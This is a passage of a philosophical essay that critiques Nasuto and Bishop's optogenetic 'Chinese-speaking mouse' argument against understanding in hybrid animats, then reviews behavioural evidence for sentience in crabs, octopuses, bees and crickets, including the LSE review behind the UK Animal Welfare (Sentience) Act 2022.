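Optogenetics gives much finer control. Certain algae and bacteria make proteins, called opsins, that respond to light by letting charged particles through the cell's outer membrane or pumping them across it. Researchers put the gene for one of these proteins into a harmless virus and inject the virus into an animal's brain. Infected neurons make the protein, and researchers can limit this to one type of neuron. They shine light into the brain through an optical fibre.

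Blue light opens channelrhodopsin, a protein channel that lets positive charge into the neuron and makes it fire. Halorhodopsin is a pump that moves negative charge into the neuron under yellow light, which keeps it from firing. Each effect starts and stops within thousandths of a second. An experimenter can switch one kind of cell on or off while its neighbours, which don't make the protein, don't respond to the light.

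In 2011 Stuber, Sparta and colleagues, in *Excitatory transmission from the amygdala to nucleus accumbens facilitates reward seeking*, used this technique on the fibres that run from the amygdala, which has an important role in emotional learning, to the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in seeking rewards. A review, *Optogenetic dissection of amygdala functioning*, summarises the results. Mice poked their noses into a hole to receive bursts of light on these fibres, at 20 pulses per second. Stimulating the fibres that run to the accumbens from the prefrontal cortex didn't have the same effect. When the researchers used light to silence the amygdala fibres, the mice worked less for sugar.

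This experiment solves the practical problem, but these mice were still doing what they wanted to do. Nasuto and Bishop turned to an experiment from Karl Deisseroth's laboratory at Stanford for a case in which a mouse moved without wanting to. *Targeting and Readout Strategies for Fast Optical Neural Control* (Gradinaru, Thompson and colleagues, 2007) describes ways to deal with the variety of cells in the brain and the speed at which they signal. In Nasuto and Bishop's description, a mouse was exploring freely when the researchers shone light on its right motor cortex, which controls movement on the left side of the body. The mouse, which had received no training or reward, began to turn left and kept turning in an unnatural way until the light went off, then went back to exploring.

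Later equipment does this without a cable. *Wireless multi-lateral optofluidic microsystems for real-time programmable optogenetics and photopharmacology* describes implants on both sides of the motor cortex of freely moving mice, each of which can deliver light and drugs separately.

### The argument in steps

Nasuto and Bishop combine the precision of the reward experiment with the forced movement of the left-turning mouse. They add a closed loop, in which the light depends on the mouse's brain activity and behaviour, as the stimulation did when Bakkum's group trained a culture to move in one direction. The mouse sees Chinese characters, the light imposes a sequence of activity on its brain, and the mouse presses levers. Ten levers and four presses per character give 10,000 codes, enough for ordinary Chinese. If the characters mean "Did the man eat his hamburger?", the mouse taps out the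 code for "no".

Nobody has built this mouse, and Nasuto and Bishop point out that Selmer Bringsjord had earlier imagined a similar operation on Searle himself. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. Carrying out formal operations is not enough, by itself, for understanding.
2. The actions that the light imposes on the mouse don't arise from the mouse's own needs.
3. A creature understands what it is doing only if its actions arise from its needs in the right way.
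4. Therefore the mouse doesn't understand its Chinese answers, even though it has a complete living body.
5. A hybrid animat that gets the same kind of training has less of a body than the mouse, so it doesn't understand what it does either.

The claims about needs mainly concern the direction of cause and effect. In an ordinary mouse, an empty stomach leads to a search for food, and the search changes what the mouse sees and smells. In the driven mouse, light moves the legs, and the movement uses energy and makes the mouse hungrier. The need is an effect of the behaviour when it should have been the cause.

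Nasuto and Bishop are cautious about the conclusion. They "do not expect" the mouse to understand the story, and think it "extremely unlikely" that it would ever acquire intentionality for behaviour imposed on it in this way. They are more confident in their closing remarks, where they describe the argument as a demonstration.

### The 2015 version

In 2015 Nasuto and Bishop, with Etienne Roesch and Matthew Spencer, published a revised, explicitly conditional version of their argument. They now claim that if the Chinese Room argument works against ordinary programs, it also works against robots and hybrids as engineers currently build them. This is a sensible change, because examples involving mice won't persuade anyone who thinks Searle was wrong to begin with. But in their conclusion they drop the condition and say they have demonstrated that neither animats nor remote-controlled rodents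 have "any genuine understanding of the world". That is much too strong, since a remote-controlled rat can presumably still understand where its food is.

The Chinese-speaking mouse also now appears only in the title. Nasuto and colleagues now ask whether the real animals understand what they are doing, and they treat Talwar's rats and the left-turning mouse as the same kind of case. They say the rat "blindly follows motor commands". This is a step backwards from the 2013 paper's explanation that the rat was responding to a cue it had learned because it wanted a reward.

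The new argument is about constraints. On this account, a computation needs a system that changes state on its own and a constraint that shapes these changes so that a person can use the result. For example, a marble rolling down a board meets a flap that sends it left and then tips over, so the next marble goes right. If the last marble went left, the number of marbles is odd. Gravity makes the marbles roll, and the flap is the constraint that makes their rolling useful for counting. But the builder decided that left means "odd", and somebody else could use the same board to choose between two people.

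Nasuto and colleagues think that stimulating a brain or a culture of neurons is like adding a flap. The neurons are active anyway, and the experimenter shapes their activity into a pattern that means something to the experimenter. They contrast this with constraints that acquire meaning for the system itself because a selection process keeps those that have a function in the system. They add that real minds can set such constraints for themselves.

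This is a useful way to describe the left-turning mouse, because nothing in the mouse selected the pattern that made it turn. But Talwar's rats are different by the same standard. The cue to the whisker area began as an arbitrary outside signal, and the rat's brain learned to respond to it because doing so led to a reward. That looks like a selective process that gave the cue a function for the rat. A school also imposes constraints on a child's brain when it teaches multiplication, and the child may come to understand it very well. So a constraint's outside origin doesn't settle whether it can have a meaning for the creature that now has it.

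The 2015 paper also compares the driven rodent to a person with alien hand syndrome, whose hand makes movements they don't intend and may be trying to prevent. Such patients see what the hand does, as an onlooker would, but don't feel that they are making the movement. This seems a fair description of how the left-turning mouse might experience its turning, if at all.

However, the comparison is about responsibility for an action, which is different from understanding it. Suppose the alien hand of a patient who reads Chinese writes a sentence in Chinese. She didn't mean to write it, but she can read it. A second patient who knows no Chinese wouldn't understand the sentence, whether her alien hand wrote it or she copied it out on purpose. The mouse is like the second patient, and its lack of control over its paws isn't what stops it from understanding Chinese.

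### The systems reply again

The claim that formal operations aren't enough for understanding comes from Searle, and philosophers have the same objections to it here as they had in 1980. The experiment includes a mouse, a laser and a computer that contains the rules. Supporters of the systems reply can agree that the mouse doesn't understand Chinese, because they never thought Searle did. They ask whether the whole arrangement understands it.

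One could follow Searle and put everything inside the mouse, with the computer on a tiny chip in its skull. John Haugeland objected to this move when Searle made it. He compared Searle, after memorising the rules, to a patient with two personalities, one called Searle, who knows English, and one called Hao, who can read and write Chinese but can't see, hear or move. Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that Hao fails to understand it. Similarly, if a chip in a mouse's head answered questions in Chinese, it would be a mistake to judge what the chip understands by what the mouse understands.

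Nasuto and colleagues reply to Haugeland with the example of a joke. Searle may find a joke in English funny and laugh. When he processes a joke in Chinese by following the rules, he may produce the right response, but he won't feel any amusement. They think this difference in conscious experience is central to what "understand" means.

But Haugeland didn't claim that Searle would be amused. If Hao feels nothing, he doesn't find the joke funny, but he could still understand it unless understanding requires feeling. That requirement is believable for jokes, but less so for understanding that a man didn't eat his hamburger. It would also mean that whether something understands depends on whether it feels, and a living mouse is a strange example of something that feels nothing.

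Margaret Boden objected instead that a running program isn't pure syntax, because it makes things happen, such as storing data or operating a device. She argued that this gives the computer a "toe-hold" in meaning. Nasuto and colleagues answer that a processor merely obeys physical laws, and understands its program no more than a stream understands its way downhill. But neurons obey physical laws too, so they have to explain why some neurons support understanding when processors don't. They suggest the difference is that a living body has needs, which a processor lacks.

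### Does understanding have to come from needs?

The argument now depends on the claim that a creature understands its actions only if they arise from its needs. Nasuto and Bishop explicitly take this claim from the enactive approach and don't use the mouse to argue for it. Readers who reject that approach therefore have no reason to accept the claim, and those who accept it could apply the claim to animats without the mouse.

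The claim also has two possible meanings. It could mean that a creature can understand an action only if a need caused it. But when a doctor taps your knee and your leg kicks, you understand what your leg did and why, even though no need of yours caused the kick. The claim could instead mean that only creatures with needs can understand anything. This is more plausible, because you have needs, and you can use what you learned in meeting them to make sense of the kick. But the mouse has needs too. It gets hungry and knows how to find food, so this version of the claim doesn't rule out that it understands what the light makes it do.

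A footnote in the 2015 paper adds to the problem by allowing an exception for imposed behaviour that exactly matches what the animal would naturally do at that moment, given its needs and desires. Suppose the light turns a mouse to the left just as it was about to turn left towards some cheese. The light still caused the turn, so if this mouse might understand what it is doing, the cause of an action matters less than whether the action suits the mouse.

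An experimenter could easily make the Chinese answers suit the mouse by feeding it after each correct answer when it was hungry. The mouse might then learn that pressing levers leads to food, but it still wouldn't know that the question was about a hamburger. A simpler explanation is that mice can't learn Chinese, even after a lifetime of exposure to it. The example therefore produces the answer Nasuto and Bishop want whether or not their theory is right.

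A fairer test would use something a mouse can understand, such as a signal that food is on the left. Some relevant evidence comes from Huber's *Sparse Optical Microstimulation in Barrel Cortex Drives Learned Behaviour*, which reports that untrained mice readily learned to detect brief activity that light produced in a small fraction of the neurons in the touch area of the cortex. The mice could learn to use this activity even though it didn't come from anything touching them.

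Mice seem to learn such signals whether or not the stimulation is pleasant in itself. In *Optoception*, a study of whether mice perceive optogenetic disturbances of their own brains, mice could press a lever for one second of light. Some groups pressed it eagerly, which suggests that they found the stimulation rewarding, and others didn't. But all the groups did equally well when the light served as a cue in another task.

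These results count against the claim by Nasuto and colleagues that activity imposed from outside would remain as meaningless to the animal as Chinese characters are to Searle, "despite how accustomed the animal may become" to it. Whether the activity gains meaning seems to depend on what the animal can do with it. The results don't show that a mouse could come to understand a forced turn, let alone a sentence. Learning that a signal is useful is at most a modest kind of understanding, and an enactivist could say that the signals acquired meaning because the mice had a use for them.

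### Two changes at once

The mouse also differs from Searle in that something outside it forces it to act, whereas Searle reads each formal rule and decides to obey it. The debate over his room doesn't address this difference. If the mouse doesn't understand what it is doing, the reason could be that its actions come from a formal rule book or that they are forced.

Other experiments separate them. In *Human Mind Control of Rat Cyborg's Continuous Locomotion with Wireless Brain-to-Brain Interface*, people steered six rats through a brain-to-brain link, using cues and rewards like Talwar's. The person knew where the rat was supposed to go. In *Rattractor*, Sudo, Fujiwara and colleagues (2023) replaced the person with a program. A camera tracked a rat in an open field, and the program stimulated the rat's reward pathway according to its position, so that it tended to stay inside an invisible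 "virtual cage".

| Case | What produces the movements | What decides which movements to make |
|---|---|---|
| Searle in his room | Searle's own decisions | A formal rule book |
| Rat steered by a person | The rat's response to cues and rewards | A person who knows where it should go |
| Rat in a virtual cage | The rat's response to rewards | A program |
| Mouse turning left | Light on its motor cortex | An experimenter |
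| Mouse answering in Chinese | Light on its brain | A formal rule book |

The rat steered by a person doesn't know where it is going, although the person does. Formal rules can't explain its ignorance, because the route came from someone who understood it. The rat doesn't know the destination because nobody told it, and a rat controlled by a program would be ignorant for the same reason. The Chinese-speaking mouse may be another example. An animal controlled by a computer or a person often doesn't know the controller's goal, but this isn't evidence that computation can't produce understanding.

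### From the mouse to the dish

The last step of the argument is that if a mouse with a complete body doesn't understand, a culture with a poor substitute for a body won't either. This follows only if whatever stops the mouse from understanding is also present in the culture. Someone tied up in the back of a good car won't learn to drive, but that doesn't show that a beginner at the wheel of a worse car won't learn.

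Nasuto and Bishop's description leaves it unclear where the mouse's rules are. On one reading, the computer works out each answer and uses light to move the mouse's paws, so the mouse is little more than an output device. On another reading, training changes the connections in the mouse's brain until the sight of the characters alone triggers the right presses. The rules are then in the mouse's own brain, as they would be for any habit.

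The left-turning mouse supports only the keyboard version. Its turning seems alien because it starts and stops with the light. Bakkum's culture is closer to the habit version, since the training changed the neurons themselves. In the Pong experiment, the software didn't force the culture to fire in the winning pattern. These cultures also have no other behaviour for the experimenter to override, whereas the mouse would rather be exploring. So the comparison applies an intuition about the keyboard version to cultures that are more like the habit version.

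The conclusion may still be right about the hybrid animats that exist, since nothing these cultures do helps to keep them alive. Anyone who thinks that understanding depends on having something at stake can deny that these cultures understand anything. But this reason is based on facts about the cultures and doesn't depend on the zombie mouse argument. It also wouldn't apply to a future culture that had to adapt its behaviour to get its own food.

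### Why the mouse isn't a zombie

The word "zombie" is misleading here, because a philosophical zombie has no experience at all. Nasuto and Bishop's mouse has working eyes, ears and nerves, and the light controls only part of what its brain does. Both papers say that the driven animal would experience the world in a way that fits the movements imposed on it, but they deny that it would understand these movements or that the movements would be its own.

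Nasuto and Bishop sometimes treat consciousness and understanding as if a single argument covered both. In their 2013 paper, they say that robots of the usual kind offer no account of "raw feel" or of genuine understanding. But they also rely on Cosmelli and Thompson's view, in which the condition for consciousness is a brain that works together with a self-regulating body. The mouse meets that condition, so on this view it should be conscious.

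The mouse therefore can't support an argument that hybrid animats don't feel anything. The argument about understanding starts with a mouse that doesn't understand and moves down to a neuron culture with less of a body. An argument about feeling would have to start with a mouse that doesn't feel, and there is no reason to think this one doesn't. If a lever were hot, the light might keep the mouse's paw pressed against it, and the mouse would probably feel pain.

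## What behaviour shows about feeling in simple animals

Most people would agree that a mouse with its paw on a hot lever feels pain, and part of the reason is that a mouse's brain is so much like ours. It has a neocortex, the layered sheet of tissue that scientists link most closely with conscious experience in humans. Crabs and bees have no neocortex, and more than 500 million years of evolution separate them from us. Their brains may produce feelings in some other way, but we can't find out by looking for parts that resemble our own, so researchers rely heavily on behaviour.

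Pulling away from something harmful is weak evidence of pain, even though it is the most obvious sign, because a reflex moves your hand off a hot stove before you feel anything. An octopus's arm responds differently to harmful and harmless things even when it is no longer attached to a brain. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which severed arms withdrew from pinches, acid and fresh water, but not from a gentle touch or seawater.

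A lasting reaction is not much better evidence of feeling than a reflex. Many animals become more sensitive after an injury, but jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, can also become more sensitive to a stimulus they have met before. Behaviour that follows the reflex is more informative. After burning your hand on a stove, you hold it under the tap, keep it from touching things, and are more careful around the stove. You might also tolerate the heat for a moment to avoid dropping your dinner. This requires combining information about the burn with information about whatever else matters to you at the time. An animal that does something similar is relying on more than a simple reflex.

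### Eight criteria

The UK government commissioned the review to help it decide whether animal welfare law should cover two groups of invertebrates. Cephalopods include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and decapods include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The team, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch at the London School of Economics (LSE), defined sentience as the capacity to have feelings, but concentrated on unpleasant ones. They drew on more than 300 studies and looked for eight things:

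1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to damaging stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to these regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or the animal's own brain chemicals change its response to harm in the way we would expect if they changed how it felt.
5. It weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain compares them on a single scale.
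6. It protects an injury by rubbing, guarding or tending the right part of its body.
7. It learns to associate harm with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller or anaesthetic, for example by choosing a place where it can get one.

The last criterion is especially persuasive. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook injected acid into the arms of small octopuses, which then avoided the chamber where they had been injected. When she gave injured octopuses an anaesthetic, they came to prefer the chamber where they had received it. Octopuses that had not been injected with acid didn't develop this preference, so they apparently didn't like the drug for its own sake. The first criterion is the weakest, since an animal with no feelings could easily have nociceptors.

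The team graded their confidence that a group of animals meets each criterion, on a scale from none to very high, based on the amount and quality of the evidence. Low confidence means only that the evidence is thin. They counted the criteria with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight amount to very strong evidence of sentience, five or six to strong evidence, three or four to substantial evidence, and two to some evidence. With one or none, sentience is unknown or unlikely.

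| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters and caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | Some |
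| Nautiluses and penaeid shrimps | 1 | Unknown |

These differences partly reflect which animals scientists have studied. A later update, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, has squid meeting five criteria instead of four. No group clearly failed any criterion, but the team reviewed animals that already seemed likely to be sentient, and they say jellyfish might well have failed.

Anatomy alone can also count as "substantial" evidence of sentience under this scheme. An animal with nociceptors, a brain region that combines the senses, and nerves connecting the two meets three criteria, which is enough for that rating even if nobody has studied its behaviour. Birch and colleagues call the scheme a rule of thumb and warn that the criteria aren't equally important. They decided against weighting them numerically because the weights would have been somewhat arbitrary.

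### From the criteria to the law

The team recommended that UK animal welfare law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, including species that have hardly been studied. They pointed out that the law already treats all vertebrates this way. Much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats, but nobody demands a separate study of each mammal species before protecting it.

In November 2021 Lord Benyon, a government minister, proposed amending the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* (2021) to add both groups to its definition of "animal". The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* covers all cephalopods, all decapods and all vertebrates except humans, and it lets a minister add other invertebrates. The Act's explanatory notes list the LSE review among their *Related documents*.

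The Act set up an Animal Sentience Committee to question whether the government has properly considered how new policies affect animals' welfare (UFAW, *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law*, 2022). It doesn't itself ban boiling lobsters alive. The review had recommended banning this when a more humane method is available, unless the lobster is effectively stunned with electricity first. The committee has since compared the definitions of "animal" in different UK laws, in *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, and is concerned that some sentient animals may be left unprotected.

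The review argues that certainty is too much to demand when the risk of suffering is serious. The Act isn't a scientific finding that prawns feel pain, and someone could support it while thinking that sentience in prawns is an open question.

### Weighing harm against reward

Hermit crabs live in empty shells left by other animals, and they prefer *Littorina* shells to *Gibbula* shells. In 2009 Elwood and Appel gave crabs small electric shocks through wires inside their shells. Of the 22 crabs in *Gibbula* shells, 8 left, compared with 4 of the 33 in *Littorina* shells. No crab left its shell without a shock. The crabs seemed willing to put up with more to keep a better shell.

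The numbers are small, however. If the kind of shell made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in twenty (P = 0.047). If one fewer crab had left a *Gibbula* shell, P would have been about 0.09, which scientists don't usually count as significant. In a companion experiment with gradually rising voltages, crabs left the poorer shells at an average of 15.0 volts and the better ones at 17.7, but the statistical evidence was no stronger.

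Elwood and his colleague Magee later pointed out another, more mundane explanation. The shells have different shapes, so the wires in a *Gibbula* shell may have been closer to the crab's abdomen and delivered a stronger shock. They tried using smells instead. Shocked crabs were less likely to leave their shells if the water smelled of a predator, as expected if they were weighing one danger against another. But the undiluted smell of mussels, a possible food, had the same effect. Birch and colleagues therefore have only medium confidence that hermit crabs meet the fifth criterion.

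Even a perfect trade-off wouldn't require feeling. Suppose a shock pushes a crab to leave its shell with a strength of 8, while a good shell holds it back with a strength of 6 and a poor one with a strength of 3. If the crab leaves when the difference is more than 4, it will leave the poor shell, where the difference is 5, and stay in the good one, where it is 2. The experiment is evidence against a fixed reflex, but a single subtraction could produce the same result.

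The crabs' later behaviour is harder to explain so simply. Most stayed in their shells during the shocks, but when the researchers offered them a new shell afterwards, the shocked crabs were more likely than unshocked ones to move in and spent less time inspecting it first. The shocks had changed something in the crabs that persisted after the shocks ended, though it needn't have been a feeling.

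Bumblebees provide clearer evidence of a trade-off. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons, Versace and colleagues tested 41 bees with two pairs of feeders, each pair a different colour. The first pair always held a 40% sugar solution. The second held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group. After the bees had used the feeders at room temperature, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C.

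When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating two of them reduced that pair's share of the bees' meals from 50% to 30%, so the bees tended to avoid the heat. But the weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often the bees fed at the hot ones.

The bees in the experiment learned to choose feeders by colour or position before they could taste anything. On average, they landed on a feeder and left without eating 2.45 times on their first trip, but only 1.09 times on their last. They were relying on memory, so the trade-off must have happened in the brain, and it is unlikely that strong sugar simply dulled their heat sensors.

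The experiment can't rule out that the bee's brain stores a value for each colour, adding points for sugar and deducting points for heat. If each percent of sugar adds one point and heat deducts 15, a hot feeder with 40% sugar scores 25, so the bee would choose it over a cool feeder with 10% sugar but not over one with 30%. Wilson's asterisk learned the strength of its rules from rewards in a similar way, and a programmer could easily add a deduction for damage. Gibbons and colleagues say their result is consistent with pain but doesn't prove it.

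### Play, optimism and taste

A creature could also be sentient because some things feel good to it. In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Galpayage Dona, Chittka and colleagues placed small wooden balls beside the path from a bumblebee nest to a feeding area. The balls contained no food, and the 45 bees could walk straight past them to the feeding area, but the bees went out of their way to roll them. One bee did so 117 times. In a second experiment, 42 other bees got to know two chambers of different colours, only one of which contained balls. After the researchers removed the balls, the bees preferred the colour of the chamber that had contained them.

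This preference makes it unlikely that the bees were just bumping into the balls. Rolling them was evidently rewarding, in the sense that it drew bees back to the place where they had done it. It might have been fun, or evolution might have given bees a built-in reward for handling loose objects because doing so is practice for handling flowers. Younger bees rolled balls more than older ones, which fits either explanation. An engineer can give a robot this kind of reward too, and researchers were discussing "curiosity" in artificial neural networks at the Paris conference in 1990.

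A more elaborate study, *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees* (2025), tested whether one bee's good mood can spread to another. Mendl describes the method in *Shared feelings?* (2026). Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues taught each bee that flowers of one colour, such as blue, held sugar and that green ones held only water. They then offered the bees flowers of an in-between colour. People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst from ambiguous signs, so the researchers took a quick visit to these flowers as evidence of a good mood.

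Bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar visited the ambiguous flowers sooner than bees that hadn't, with 24 bees in each group. So did bees that had only spent 30 seconds with another bee that had just drunk sugar. Being with the other bee had no such effect in the dark, so smell and touch weren't enough. The effect did occur through a long transparent partition but not through a short one, perhaps because the long one forced the bees to stay closer together.

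To test whether the sugar had only made the bees more active, the researchers trained bees in a T-shaped maze, where one colour meant 50% sugar in the right arm and another meant 30% sugar in the left. When the maze was an in-between colour, bees that had just received sugar tended to choose the arm that had held the stronger solution, which being more active wouldn't explain.

The design rules out some simple explanations, but a bigger appetite might still explain the bees' choice of arm. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* discusses experiments in which bumblebees received unexpected sugar, and suggests that the sugar increases their motivation to feed, so they accept less certain signs of food. A bee that wants sugar more might also favour the arm with more of it. Meeting a bee that has just fed could increase its appetite in the same way, by signalling that food is available.

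Fei Peng, who worked on the study of spreading moods, later tried with other colleagues to separate appetite from enjoyment. Rats lick their lips after something sweet and gape after something bitter. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses these reactions to study what rats like, according to Macquarie University's *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives*. According to Smithsonian Magazine, researchers filmed bumblebees from 18 colonies as they drank. The bees moved their long tongues in and out after sugary drinks, but shook their heads, wiped their mouths and backed away after bitter or salty ones.

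The researchers also dabbed chemicals onto the bees. Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make ‘Yum’ And ‘Eww’ Faces, Study Finds* (2026) reports that dopamine and octopamine made the bees keener to feed but didn't affect their tongue movements, whereas anandamide increased the movements. Bees therefore seem to have a response to good food that is separate from appetite, but it need not be conscious. In 1978 Grill and Norgren found that rats whose brainstem had been disconnected from the rest of the brain reacted to tastes in much the same way as intact rats, and Berridge distinguishes these "liking" reactions from conscious pleasure.

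### A burned antenna

The best-controlled recent study of insect pain is probably one on house crickets, which the researchers describe in Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*. They tested 40 male and 40 female crickets under three conditions in random order: touching an antenna with a probe at 65 °C, touching it with the same probe unheated, and not touching the cricket. The heated probe was hot enough to activate damage receptors but not to cause lasting injury. The researchers filmed each cricket for 10 minutes after each condition, and the people who scored the films didn't know which condition they were watching.

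The hot probe more than doubled the chance that a cricket would groom the antenna, and crickets spent about four times as long grooming it. They groomed the heated antenna in particular, whereas after a gentle touch they divided their grooming between both. The grooming tapered off over several minutes. *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* reports that neither the cricket's sex nor more stressful surroundings made any difference. According to ScienceAlert, the team concludes that crickets now meet five of the eight criteria.

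The unheated probe rules out touch as the explanation, and the focus on one side rules out general agitation. But the heated receptors may have kept firing for several minutes and triggered a local grooming circuit. A frog whose spinal cord is cut off from its brain still uses its leg to wipe the spot where an irritant touches its skin, and adjusts the movement to the position of its body. An animal can therefore target an injury accurately without using its brain, which makes the sixth criterion weaker than it looks.

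A better test would be whether crickets with a heated antenna seek out a painkiller that unheated crickets ignore, as Crook's octopuses did. This behaviour would require learning and be much harder to explain with a local circuit.

### Natural zombies

The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson suggested in 2008 that bees may be "natural zombies", creatures that use their senses intelligently without experiencing anything. Unlike a philosophical zombie, a natural zombie isn't a physical copy of a conscious being, so a physicalist could accept that natural zombies exist and that bees are among them.

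Allen-Hermanson compares bees to people with blindsight. These people have damage to the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes, and they say they see nothing in part of their field of view. But if an experimenter flashes a light there and asks them to guess where it was, they are often right. Their brains use visual information they aren't aware of.

Allen-Hermanson argues against the theory that a perception is conscious if it represents the world and is available to guide what the creature believes and does. A bee's perceptions easily meet this condition, but the theory has to exclude blindsight, where perceptions can also guide behaviour. He argues that any version strict enough to exclude blindsight also excludes bees, along with most other animals that aren't mammals.

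People with blindsight usually need prompting and don't spontaneously reach for a glass of water they can't consciously see. Bees act on what they see without prompting. This difference helps explain why bees seem more conscious than blindsight patients, but it isn't decisive. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a patient who was blind after damage to the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything, though he wasn't aware of seeing the obstacles.

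A more serious objection is that blindsight results from an injury to a brain that normally produces experience. It shows that some perceptions can guide a human without being conscious, but not whether a bee's perceptions are like those or like our conscious ones. People with healthy brains also process plenty of information unconsciously, and we don't conclude that they are zombies. Allen-Hermanson needs a reason to think that all of a bee's perceptions are unconscious.

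Blindsight is also about seeing, whereas sentience is about feeling good or bad. But Mendl notes some evidence that emotional reactions can be unconscious too. In one experiment, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger showed thirsty people either smiling or angry faces, too briefly for them to notice. Those shown smiling faces then poured and drank more, but the two groups reported no difference in mood. If this can happen to a person, a bee could become "optimistic" without feeling any better.

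### How much theory do we need?

In *The Search for Invertebrate Consciousness* (2020), Birch describes three ways to look for consciousness in simple animals. One, the "theory-heavy" approach, starts with a complete theory of consciousness based on human evidence and checks whether the animal satisfies it. For example, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once, so we would look for a similar broadcast in a bee. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein also take this approach when they argue from a theory about brain structure that insects have experience.

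Humans are a poor guide to the minimum needed for consciousness. Even if all conscious perceptions in humans involve a broadcast to dozens of systems, we don't know whether a broadcast to three would be enough. A theory that requires the full human arrangement will exclude bees almost automatically, but one that requires much less goes beyond the evidence from humans.

A "theory-neutral" approach looks for a range of behaviours that seem to go with feeling, without choosing a theory. The eight LSE criteria are fairly close to this, although the team also assumed that behaviour is stronger evidence when it requires the brain to combine information. But without any theory, we have little reason to treat a behaviour as a sign of feeling. For each item on the list, a sceptic can describe a mechanism that produces the same behaviour without feeling, as one can with the crabs and the bees, so adding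 more items won't persuade them.

Birch prefers a "theory-light" approach, which makes one assumption about what consciousness does. He assumes that perceiving something consciously makes a cluster of tasks easier for a creature than perceiving it unconsciously does. These tasks may include learning to link two events separated in time, adjusting quickly when a rule reverses, and connecting information from different senses.

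Researchers could test this by training bees on coloured signals and then "masking" some of them, which means showing another image so soon afterwards that a person wouldn't notice the signal. If masking removed the whole cluster of abilities at once but left simpler responses intact, bees would show the same pattern as people do when they perceive something without being conscious of it.

Insects have some of these abilities. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that fruit flies can learn to link an event with harm that follows after a delay, and that some insects get faster at adjusting when learned associations are reversed. But finding these abilities separately in different insects doesn't show that they appear and disappear together in a single insect.

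Even if masking does make the cluster of abilities disappear together in bees, there may be a simpler reason. Masking weakens a signal, and a weak signal will probably disrupt difficult tasks before easy ones. So several demanding abilities could disappear together in a creature that was never conscious of anything. Birch's approach would be more convincing if researchers could match the strength of masked and unmasked signals, so that bees did equally well on easy tasks with both and only the cluster differed. The approach also mainly tests conscious perception, so researchers would need to adapt it to find out whether bees feel pain.

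### Assuming that all animals are conscious

In her 2024 article "All Animals Are Conscious", the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that scientists should stop asking which animals are conscious, assume that all of them are, and investigate how their experiences differ. She argues that the search for markers of consciousness has held the science back. Researchers have based their theories mostly on humans and other mammals, then looked for human-like signs in other animals. Studying very simple animals, such as tiny worms, might show that consciousness depends on much less than those theories suggest.

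Her proposal would change which experiments seem worth doing. Researchers could study what a cricket's experience might be like without first proving that crickets are conscious, just as doctors ask patients where it hurts without first proving that the patients are conscious.

But to find out what consciousness depends on, we need to compare cases where it is present with cases where it is absent. Sponges are animals with no neurons, so if we assume they are conscious, we can't use them to test whether consciousness requires a nervous system. Andrews could reply that researchers can compare different states of the same animal, such as a worm before and after a dose of anaesthetic. That would show what the drug changes, but we would still be assuming that the worm had experiences before the dose.

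An assumption can be useful for research without being likely to be true. Andrews gives scientists a reason to study worms as if they were conscious, but that reason isn't evidence that they are.

### Like effects, like causes

In *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* (2016), Michael Tye applies Isaac Newton's rule that we should assign the same causes to the same natural effects as far as possible. When people guard an injury or give something up to avoid further harm, pain is often the cause. If a crab does the same, Tye thinks we have reason to believe that it is in pain too, unless we know of a defeater, a fact that cancels or weakens this evidence. This approach doesn't require a full theory of consciousness or a blanket assumption about animals.

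If you hear your neighbour groaning through the wall, you have reason to think he is hurt. If you then learn that he is rehearsing a play, you no longer have much reason to think so, even though the groans sound the same. A crab's lack of a neocortex doesn't obviously undermine the evidence from its behaviour in this way, because birds don't have one either and few scientists doubt that birds feel.

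Tye's rule, that similar effects are evidence of similar causes, works best when the effects are closely alike. A crab leaving its shell and a person leaving a badly paid but painless job for a better one are both "making a trade-off", but only because the phrase is so general. The effect must also reliably have the same cause in humans. Conscious pain makes a person look for a painkiller, but a reflex pulls their hand off a hot stove, so by Tye's rule a crab's withdrawal is no evidence of pain.

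Behaviour is stronger evidence of feeling when it would be less likely without feeling. If a crab that felt nothing would probably still trade off avoiding shocks against keeping a good shell, then seeing a crab do so is only weak evidence of pain. Similarly, a robot that matches an animal is better evidence of a shared mechanism when the match is surprising.

We can't tell from Tye's rule what a crab without feelings would do. One way to find out is to test whether a machine that presumably feels nothing can produce the same behaviour. The biologist Shelley Adamo has used robots in this way to argue against the idea that insects feel pain.

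## Whether a robot's doing the same cancels the evidence

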